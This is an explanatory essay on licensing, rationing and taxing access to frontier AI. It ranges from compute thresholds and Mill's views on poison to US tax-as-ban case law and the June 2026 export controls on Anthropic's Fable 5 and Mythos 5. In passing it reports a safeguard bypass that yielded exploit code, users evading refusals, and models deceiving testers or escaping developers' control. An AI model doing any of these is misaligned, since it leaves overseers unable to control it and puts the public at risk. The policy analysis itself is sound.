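# Licensing, rationing and taxing access to frontier AI

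## What are licences, quotas and taxes on AI access, and what are they for?

Licences, quotas and taxes on AI access are rules that limit who may build, release or use the most capable AI models, or how much they may do so, without banning it for everyone. A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before training, releasing, exporting or using a model. A quota is a fixed limit on how much computing power or access is available, or on how many people or organisations may have it. A tax raises the price but sets no fixed limit, so each buyer decides how much to buy. Governments have long used such rules for medicines, fisheries and tobacco, but most of those for AI are still proposals.

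A licence usually restricts who can do something and imposes duties on those who are allowed to do it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gives the example of the English Ale Houses Act of 1552, which required every pub to hold a licence and made the licence holder answerable for disorder among the customers. Proposals to license AI developers would do both as well.

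### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, unlike a program that only screens drug molecules. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, limit the term to models that could have capabilities posing severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because developers often cannot tell what a model can do until they have built it and tested it at length. Few companies build these models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems.

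Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The figure for a training run is the total number of operations, not the number per second. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, set its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

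Legislators like compute because it is a number and because, until recently, more of it reliably meant a more capable model. But it is only a rough proxy for capability. In September 2024, about two weeks before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer after the user has asked. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside the bill. A FLOP threshold can therefore miss capable models. It can also catch ordinary ones as compute gets cheaper, which is why an amendment to SB 1047 added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

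Companies measure and price the use of a model in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The hardware can be modest. Brookings cites a leaked Google email on how much one person with a good laptop could do in an evening of experimenting with open models.

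### Where a restriction can attach

A government can step in at four points between the factory and the user. The earliest is the supply of chips, the specialised processors that fill data centres, which officials can count because they are physical objects. Since October 2022, US exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. A rule of January 2025 would have added quotas on how many chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Developers can also rent chips that they cannot import, and Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that new American rules of November 2026 restrict remote access as well. Taxes at this stage mostly fall on data centres. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*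 (2026) describes several, including Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed 10% excise on data centres' gross revenue.

The next stage is training, the run of weeks or months that produces the model. A licence here would require a developer to get approval before starting a run above some size, and a quota would cap the size itself. Taxes are rare at this stage. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who pays, from data-centre operators to employers who automate jobs, and none of the 34 falls on a training run itself. The nearest is a tax on data, which model makers would pay along with platforms and data brokers.

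Release is the moment when a developer opens a model to customers or publishes its weights. The Trump administration has a voluntary pre-release review that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would go further and give the federal government power to stop a release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A power to block is weaker than a licence because the developer can release a model without waiting for approval, unless the authority acts. The closest thing to a quota at release came in June 2026, when OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to select partners (Fortune, 2026).

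Finally, controls can apply to use, query by query. Developers can ration a sensitive capability through trusted access, opening it only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. A tax on use is easy to run because, as an opinion article in The American Prospect points out, AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026), a House bill introduced in August, would use that count. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the opening rates as 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever brings in more, with both rates rising as unemployment rises above 5%.

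| Point | Licence | Quota or rationing | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US export licence for advanced AI chips | Country caps in a US rule of January 2025, dropped before they applied | Proposed 10% excise on data-centre revenue |
| Training | Proposed in 2023 for the largest developers | Ceiling on the FLOP in one run, so far only an idea | None among Ramzanali's 34 |
| Release | Licence to deploy, an option in Anderljung and colleagues | GPT-5.6 open at first to select partners only | None among Ramzanali's 34 |
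| Use | US export controls on foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Trusted access for vetted users | Proposed 2% on the value of tokens |

Open-weight models disrupt this scheme because, after release, no intermediary company can check users or count tokens. The House bill partly addresses this. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that a company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. That might work for an employer with payroll records, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

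### The dangers

Supporters of these instruments have three dangers in mind, and a restriction that suits one of them may be useless against another.

Misuse is the most familiar risk. Someone with bad intentions gets help from a model that they could not have got elsewhere, for instance in making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals, and the same question may come from an attacker or a security engineer. In their summary of the 2023 paper, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager add that frontier models are harder to train than to use, so far more people have the means to misuse one than to build one. Release and use are therefore the natural points at which to act, and release is the last real opportunity if the model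 is open-weight. Controls on chips help less, because using a model takes only a small fraction of the hardware needed to develop it.

Loss of control starts inside the company, when a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its testers or escaping the environment it runs in. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, programs that work without constant human supervision, escaped their developers' control. No customer has to be involved, so a licence that applies only at release could come too late. Restrictions on training, or on the chips it requires, come early enough, as would rules on how a company may use a model internally before anyone outside has seen it.

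Racing between developers makes the other two dangers worse. A developer that spends six more months on testing may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not. Every developer then has a reason to cut testing short, including those that would go slower if the rest did too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, as one would expect from somebody in that position. A restriction eases the pressure only if it applies to all the competitors. Chips look like the best place to apply one, because all the developers need them and few firms can make them. A common ceiling on training runs would ease the pressure more directly, if anyone could enforce it.

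A national rule binds only domestic competitors. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds argued that taxing AI development slows it down or sends it elsewhere, and said he would rather have the decisions made in America than in China. His objection also applies to a licence or a ceiling on training that one country adopts alone. It has less force against export controls on chips, which are meant to slow the foreign rival. But those controls are themselves part of a race between countries, and it isn't obvious that they make the leading domestic developers any more patient.

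The measures now under discussion cover some of these dangers better than others. Anthropic's draft bill, as CNA describes it, would let a court halt a model over an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It therefore covers misuse and loss of control, but not racing. The tax proposals mostly address other concerns. Casar's bill would fund public jobs, and Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI include public revenue, the burden of data centres on their neighbours and the political power of large companies. A tax might still make AI safer, though its sponsors have not designed it for that purpose.

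### Why developers may accept too much risk

The case for any intervention rests on externalities, which are harms that an activity causes to people who had no part in the decision to carry it out. Factory smoke is the standard example. When a developer releases a frontier model early, it takes the revenue, while other people bear most of the harm if the release goes wrong.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a company earns an extra $5 billion by skipping a round of tests, but this creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion. The company owns only $100 billion and cannot pay out more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. On average, skipping the tests therefore leaves even a careful, well-meaning company $4 billion better off and everyone else $19 billion worse off after compensation.

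Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in favour of public licensing, makes the same argument from company law. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The law allows this because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can usually pay the victims afterwards. After a catastrophe there may be nobody left to compensate, or not enough money in the world to do it, so the article concludes that only control in advance will do. It also argues that large spending commitments make it hard for a company to pause, whatever its safety researchers recommend. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it on terms it cannot cancel.

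The argument has a gap, though. My figures above would be incomplete without the users.

If they gain more than $15 billion from the earlier release, beyond what they pay for it, then skipping the tests is worth the risk for society as a whole. Developers do not capture all the benefits of their models or pay for all the harm, so their private calculations are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. But this externality does not establish that the acceptable amount is much lower, or whether a licence, a quota or a tax equal to the harm would best correct the error.

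### How the idea entered AI policy

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical (O'Brien 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). He proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could revoke the licence. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the fullest early treatment of the idea. They were more cautious than Altman. They listed licensing as one option alongside registration, reporting and a supervisor with enforcement powers, and their summary left open whether a licensing regime was warranted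 yet. Critics such as the Brookings author replied that licences would protect the incumbents who were asking for them. The industry's attitude later changed, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press. Fortune (2025) contrasted that testimony with what he had said in 2023.

The idea returned in 2026, and this time the government acted before any legislation passed. In June, besides the pressure on OpenAI, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it as audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties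 for larger developers. The Senate draft appeared in September, as did the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an outright prohibition that Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) announced together with Senator Bernie Sanders. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, when news of Anthropic's own draft came out. The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses, and Ron Wyden, who has drafted an excise tax on data centres, is to chair the Senate committee that writes tax law.

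## How does restricting access differ from banning it?

A ban makes something illegal for everyone, whatever they can prove or pay, while a licence, quota or tax still lets some people do it lawfully. But a licence that nobody gets, or a tax that nobody can afford, has the same effect as a ban, and governments have sometimes written such rules on purpose. The classic discussion of when a restriction becomes a ban is in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considers alcohol and poison.

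### Mill on drink and poison

Mill starts from the principle that people answer to society only for conduct that harms others, which society may punish if its own protection requires it. If someone's conduct concerns only themselves, others may advise them, argue with them or avoid them. Mill puts ordinary drunkenness in this category, so he thinks the state may not forbid it. He then asks whether the state may discourage it by making drink more expensive or harder to find.

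Mill argues that a tax whose sole purpose is to make alcoholic drinks harder to get is "a measure differing only in degree from their entire prohibition", and is justified only if prohibition would be. His reason is that a higher price amounts to a prohibition for people who cannot afford it and a fine on those who can for having a particular taste.

Mill then makes an exception that reverses much of this. A state has to raise money, and in most countries it cannot do so without taxing some goods, which some people then can't afford. He argues that it should therefore tax the goods people can most easily do without, especially those it considers harmful in more than very moderate quantities. He approves of taxing alcohol up to the rate that raises the most revenue, provided the state needs the money. The same rate can therefore be legitimate or illegitimate depending on its purpose, which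 is awkward because the drinker pays the same either way.

Mill is harsher on limits to the number of sellers, though he accepts licences that hold sellers accountable. He would let only people of known good character sell drink for consumption on the spot. He would also regulate their opening hours and withdraw the licence after repeated disorder, much like the English statute of 1552. But he would not let the authorities cut the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because that inconveniences every customer on account of the some who would drink too much. He thinks such a policy suits only a society that treats its workers as "children or savages".

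Poison is a closer parallel to AI, because the victim is usually somebody else. Mill writes that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, it would be right to ban their manufacture and sale. But poisons also have innocent uses, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects everyone else who buys them. He accepts compulsory warning labels, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

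In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill recommends that sellers of poison keep a register. The seller writes down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity sold, then asks what the poison is for and records the answer. If the buyer has no prescription, the law might also require a witness. This process takes an honest buyer a few minutes and creates evidence against a poisoner.

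The argument against deterrent taxes mostly does not carry over to conduct that endangers other people. If the state has no business interfering with a choice at all, a small interference is wrong for the same reason as a large one, so a tax is wrong if it is a lesser degree of prohibition. Once the choice harms others, some interference is legitimate, and the state has to get the degree right. A small harm may justify a small tax even where a ban would be absurd.

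Mill's concern for the honest buyer does apply to AI, since most people who buy AI services mean no harm with them. He counts restrictions on poisons, like the ban on importing opium into China, as interference with the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. He also warns that the state can abuse its power to prevent crime much more easily than its power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Even on his principles, harm to others does not always justify interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but nobody thinks the law should stop him.

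The register deters poisoners by making them afraid of getting caught. It therefore works only if the offender has that fear and the harm is limited enough for punishment afterwards to be of some use. These limits mattered less in 1859. A register would do little to stop a person who is willing to die in the attack, or to make up for a weapon that has killed thousands. In such cases a government has to keep some people from buying at all, and then it matters a great deal which people the rule excludes.

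### The same reduction, different people

In an invented example, an online service costs $20 per person to provide and sells at that price. Its 800 ordinary users value it at between $20 and $100, spread evenly over that range. The average user values it at $60 and so gains $40 after paying, which economists call surplus. The total surplus is $32,000. Eight attackers also use the service and would pay any price for it, but their gains are not counted.

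Now the government adds a tax of $40, which raises the price to $60. The 400 ordinary users who value the service at less than $60 stop using it. They had been gaining $20 each on average, so the loss is $8,000. The other 400 pay $16,000 in tax, but the treasury can spend that money on something useful, so this is a transfer, not a loss. All eight attackers pay the tax and keep using the service.

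A lottery for half the places, with no resale, also leaves 400 ordinary users, but they are chosen at random. The 400 who lose their places, many of whom valued the service highly, had been gaining $40 each on average, so the loss is $16,000. The lottery also removes about four attackers, however.

With a licence, an official checks everyone who applies. Suppose the official correctly refuses six of the attackers and wrongly refuses 80 ordinary users. If those 80 are a random sample of ordinary users, refusing them costs 80 times $40, or $3,200.

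| Rule | Ordinary users left | Attackers left | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 800 | 8 | $0 |
| Tax of $40 | 400 | 8 | $8,000 |
| Lottery for half the places | 400 | about 4 | $16,000 |
| Licence | 720 | 2 | $3,200 |
| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | $32,000 |
| Tax of $80 | 0 | 8 | $32,000 |

The $40 tax and the lottery reduce total use by almost the same amount, but they exclude different people, which a regulator who looked only at total use would miss. The tax keeps the users who value the service most, along with every attacker. The lottery excludes half the attackers but costs everyone else twice as much as the tax does. The $80 tax is the worst rule in the table because it costs honest people as much as a ban does and stops no attackers.

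$40 is also the rate that raises the most money from ordinary users. At $30 the treasury would collect $15,000 from 500 of them, and at $50 it would collect the same amount from 300. Mill could therefore have approved of this tax as a source of revenue, even though it does nothing to protect against the attackers.

The licence works well only because the official can tell attackers from other people. Refusing 86 applicants at random would catch fewer than one attacker on average. Checking people at $10 each would add about $8,000, which would make the licence cost more than the $40 tax, though the licence would still remove some attackers.

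Going from the licence to the ban removes the last two attackers and costs ordinary users another $28,800, or $14,400 per attacker. That is too much if each attacker would do only $1,000 of damage, but well worth paying if one of them might start an epidemic.

The example understates how well a tax can work. It is reasonable to assume that terrorists will pay anything, but a spammer who sends millions of messages watches his costs, and a modest tax might make spamming unprofitable. A tax also works better when every use does a little harm, because it removes the uses that people value least. But "value" here means what people are able and willing to pay, so, as in Mill's complaint about price, a poor student who would gain a lot from the service may stop using it before a rich one who would gain little.

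### How to recognise a disguised ban

For honest users the tax of $80 is a ban in everything but name. Real cases are harder to recognise, because the rule rarely comes with a table of who will drop out. Five questions help:

1. Can someone who is willing to comply do so, and still carry on with the activity?
2. Has the authority published its criteria?
3. Does it have to decide by a deadline, and can a refused applicant appeal?
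4. Does anyone in fact get through?
5. Would the authority be content if many people did?

Published criteria, deadlines and appeals matter most for licences. An official who wants to block an application can leave it unanswered instead of refusing it and having to give reasons. A company that waits two years for a reply has in effect been banned for two years, without anyone having to defend that decision. If the criteria are vague, the authority can also keep asking for more documents. These safeguards are therefore directly relevant to export controls like those of June 2026, but less so to taxes, because paying a tax does not normally require permission.

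A licensing rule can have a pass rate of zero without being a disguised ban, because there may be no applicant who yet meets a sensible standard. Suppose a regulator will license a frontier model only if its developer can show that no user could get help from it with a biological weapon. Users often get around models' refusals, so perhaps no developer could show this today. The rule is a severe licence that works as a temporary halt if the regulator would license the first developer who could, but it is a ban if the regulator would raise the standard instead.

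That makes the last question the most important, and also the hardest to answer, because it concerns intentions. Legislators rarely say that they hope nobody will comply, but their budgets and staffing are evidence of what they expect. A government that expects people to pay a tax forecasts the revenue and plans to spend it, and one that expects to grant licences hires staff to process applications.

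### Matches, marijuana and machine guns

American history has three good cases for examining these questions. All three are taxes, because for a long time Congress could tax many things it had no clear power to ban.

Matches made with white phosphorus poisoned the workers who produced them, often causing "phossy jaw", a disease that destroys the jawbone. By 1909 many European countries had banned the matches. In the United States no state wanted to act first, for fear that its factories would move elsewhere, and the federal government lacked the power to regulate production within a state. So in 1912 Congress passed *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches*, which set a tax of two cents per hundred matches. Manufacturers had to register, post a bond of at least $1,000, pack the matches in boxes of fixed sizes and stick a tax stamp on each box. The tax on the smallest case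 a factory could pack, 14,400 matches, was $2.88.

The requirements were published, and any manufacturer who registered and paid could lawfully go on making the matches. But production stopped when the tax began in July 1913, because factories could use a safe, untaxed substitute. Officials had wanted this result. Before the tax took effect, the Bureau of Labor's *List of Industrial Poisons* (1912) predicted that it would end the manufacture and use of the matches in the United States. The Act also openly banned importing and exporting them, which Congress did have the power to do.

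So a tax can have clear, published rules and still be a disguised ban. This one was a good law that ended a horrible disease with little burden on anyone who wanted to light a fire. It did not deceive the public, who could read about its purpose in a government bulletin. Lawmakers disguised the ban as a tax to get around a gap in federal power.

The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 was harder to comply with. *Not the Power to Destroy* (Cooter and Siegel, 2012) describes how the Act relied mainly on a tax of $100 an ounce (more than $2,000 in today's money). Suppliers owed this tax if they transferred marijuana to an unregistered buyer without the official order form and the buyer had not paid the tax. Doctors and others in the legal trade could register for a small fee, and the tax on transfers to them was only $1 an ounce.

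An ordinary buyer who was willing to pay the higher rate also had to put his name and address on a form that state police could inspect, and by the 1960s possession was a crime in every state. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Timothy Leary, the psychologist and LSD advocate, because obeying the Act would have meant incriminating himself. The government's lawyers had argued that someone in his position could not have obtained the form anyway, which would mean that an ordinary buyer had no way to comply. The Act therefore amounted to a ban for nearly everyone except doctors, whose access it only restricted. Congress replaced it with an open prohibition in 1970.

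The machine-gun rules began as a heavy tax, and a ban came later. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, makers and importers of machine guns, sawn-off shotguns and silencers paid $500 a year, dealers paid $200 a year, and each sale was taxed another $200. One dealer's lawyers complained that he would have to pay $400 to sell a $10 weapon. According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), 27 dealers paid the annual tax in 1934 and 22 paid it in 1935. A few dealers therefore kept trading lawfully, though Congress may not have wanted many more to do so.

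Inflation has greatly reduced the real value of the tax on machine gun sales, which is still $200 but was worth nearly $5,000 in today's money when it began. These guns are scarce now because a law of May 1986 closed the register to new ones. With official approval and payment of the tax, a private buyer may still acquire a machine gun that was lawfully registered before then, but not one made since.

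This bans newer guns and works as a quota on older ones. The number of older guns in private hands cannot grow, but people trade them, and they commonly sell for more than $10,000. Someone who looked only at the tax rate would think the rules had become far more relaxed since 1934. People could make the same mistake with any combination of instruments, because a cheap licence is of little use if the quota is full.

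### When is a tax really a penalty?

American judges have had to draw this line because the Constitution lets Congress tax things that it may not otherwise control. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred goods made with child labour from interstate trade. Congress then tried a tax of a tenth of the year's net profits on any factory that employed a child under 14 or any mine that employed one under 16. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina received a bill for $6,312.79 because one boy under 14 had worked in its factory. The company paid under protest and sued.

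The company won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), where Chief Justice William Howard Taft explained why this tax was a penalty. The amount was heavy and bore no relation to the offence, since a company owed the same for employing one child for a day as for employing five hundred for a year. Only employers who knew that the child was under age had to pay, and knowledge is normally a condition of punishment, not of taxation. Department of Labor officials could inspect the factory, as well as tax collectors. Taft wrote that a court would have to be blind not to see that the purpose was to stop children from working.

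Ten years earlier, as president, Taft had signed the match tax, and his reasoning as a judge did not threaten taxes of that kind. He wrote that if Congress taxes a commodity, the Court might not be free to infer a prohibition merely because the tax is heavy. Earlier judges had upheld a tax of ten cents a pound on margarine coloured yellow, when white margarine was taxed at a quarter of a cent, and a 10% tax on state bank notes that seemed likely to eliminate them. The Court struck down the child labour tax because it came with a detailed code of conduct. The distinction is rather formal, since the match tax ended an industry, while the child labour tax would have let furniture makers carry on with adult workers.

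Fifteen years later the U.S. Supreme Court almost entirely stopped looking for bans disguised as taxes. In *Sonzinsky* a dealer who had not paid the firearms tax argued that its real purpose was to suppress the trade. The Court answered that "Every tax is in some measure regulatory" and that judges should not inquire into the hidden motives of Congress. The tax only had to raise some revenue, and it raised $4,400 a year from 22 dealers paying $200 each. Levy (1986) concludes in an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Sonzinsky v. United States*, that the spirit of the child labour decision was dead. In 1950 the Court went further and upheld the marijuana tax. Cooter and Siegel quote its view that a tax remains valid even if it "definitely deters" the activity and the revenue is negligible.

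Some limits remained. In 1935 the Court struck down a $1,000 federal charge on liquor dealers who broke state law, because a payment that depends on committing a crime is a punishment. In 1994 it applied similar reasoning to a Montana tax on illegal drugs, which the state collected only after an arrest and part of which was more than eight times the drugs' market value. Levy notes that the Court also limited the enforcement of the compulsory registration that accompanied many of these taxes, in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). But Congress could set a plain tax on a lawful activity as high as it liked.

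The distinction between a tax and a penalty mattered again in 2012. The Affordable Care Act told most Americans to buy health insurance or make a payment, which the statute called a penalty. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not order people to buy insurance, so the rule could survive only as a tax. Cushman's *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power* traces the distinction the justices used back to the child labour case. In the main opinion in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, Chief Justice Roberts (2012) went through Taft's reasons for calling the child labour tax a penalty and found that the same tests supported treating this payment as a tax. The payment could never exceed the price of insurance and would usually be far lower. Someone on $35,000 a year would owe about $60 a month, when a policy cost around $400. The payment did not depend on what the person knew or intended.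 The tax service collected it and could not prosecute anyone for failing to pay.

Roberts also relied on an official forecast that four million people a year would pay instead of buying insurance. Congress seemed untroubled by this, so he inferred that it had not meant to create "four million outlaws". He thus used a published estimate, rather than guesses about motive, to judge whether the authority would be content if many people got through.

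His opinion also contains a good reply to Mill. Roberts wrote that a tax leaves a person with a "lawful choice", because someone who pays it has obeyed the law and the government can do nothing more to them. Someone who disobeys a command may go to prison, lose the right to vote, struggle to find work and have the conviction held against them in a custody dispute. So a tax and a ban are legally different in kind, even where their effects on behaviour differ only in degree. This difference protects people who can afford the tax, but Mill's description is still accurate for those who can't.

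Roberts declined to say when a tax becomes so punitive that it stops being one. Cooter and Siegel argue that judges should ignore the name and look at the effect Congress could reasonably have expected. The charge is a tax if people will do less of the activity but many will continue and pay. It is a penalty if almost everyone will stop, so that it raises little or no money, even if the statute explicitly permits the activity. By this standard a parking fine is a tax, because many drivers weigh it against their time and decide to overstay. Speeding fines that rise with each offence are penalties, and drivers who keep getting them lose their licences.

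The two approaches give different answers for the hypothetical $80 tax. Under *Sonzinsky*, it might well count as a tax because it would raise some revenue, $640 from the eight attackers. Cooter and Siegel would call it a penalty, even though a few people with unusual preferences still pay it. Their test is more useful for predicting what a rule does, but it depends on a forecast, and forecasts about a new technology can be badly wrong. A rate that looks moderate when Congress passes it could stop an activity a year later if the untaxed price falls sharply, or barely affect it if demand rises sharply.

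The constitutional question is less pressing for AI than it was for child labour, because companies sell AI services across the whole country and Congress can probably regulate them directly under its power over interstate commerce. Taft remarked that the difference between a tax and a penalty may not matter where the same government can impose both. Congress would therefore not need to disguise a ban on AI as a tax, as it did with matches, though it might still find a tax easier to vote for. The token tax in Casar's bill is clearly a tax and not a penalty, since its sponsors need companies to keep paying it. A tax high enough to stop every training run above a certain size would be much closer to a penalty, because it would be expected to raise no revenue.

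## What happened when the US government restricted two companies' models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. It ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at first, and OpenAI agreed. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI models, so officials used export rules with Anthropic and persuasion with OpenAI.

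### The order of 2 June

Both episodes followed an executive order that provided for a voluntary procedure. President Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed signing because he disliked parts of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed the shorter version on 2 June.

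The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals only with cyberattacks in its part on new models. It required federal agencies to set up, within 60 days, a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers within the same 60 days. A developer could ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

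The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order also includes a reassurance for the industry that nothing in the section on new models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But it does not forbid these requirements. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A developer could not sue on the basis of the order either, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.

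### Anthropic switches off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with safeguards that block many requests about hacking. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few vetted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He told the company it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including students in the US on visas and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

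The directive allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The company's other models stayed available. That evening, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) to the recall of a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that already checked its customers' passports could have complied with the same directive and kept serving Americans.

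Officials were worried about a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Sacks gave the fullest public statement of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. He said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He claimed that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and he presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

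Anthropic replied that the marginal risk was about zero. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration code. If this is right, attackers who lost access to Fable could easily get the same help elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

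Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a lot of money at stake, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The stronger worry is that a similar trick might unlock much more of the underlying model's abilities, which the safeguards keep from Fable users. By Anthropic's account, that model can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. But nobody had shown that the trick went that far. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a bypass that worked broadly, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

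Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt almost all new releases. That seems right. Officials can still respond to a particular bypass, but they need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones, and at the time neither they nor the industry had an agreed scale for severity.

Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein notes that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new restriction. He also mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But less than two weeks later it made a request to OpenAI, which suggests that officials weren't concerned only with Anthropic, although Anthropic had been given an order rather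 than a request.

### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

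On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. Mythos remained available only to approved organisations. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more innocent programming work. The company published four commitments as well:

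- early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- quick notice to officials of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research with the government
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it was a concession to get Fable back. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, just before he announced that he was easing the restriction.

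### OpenAI lets officials approve its customers

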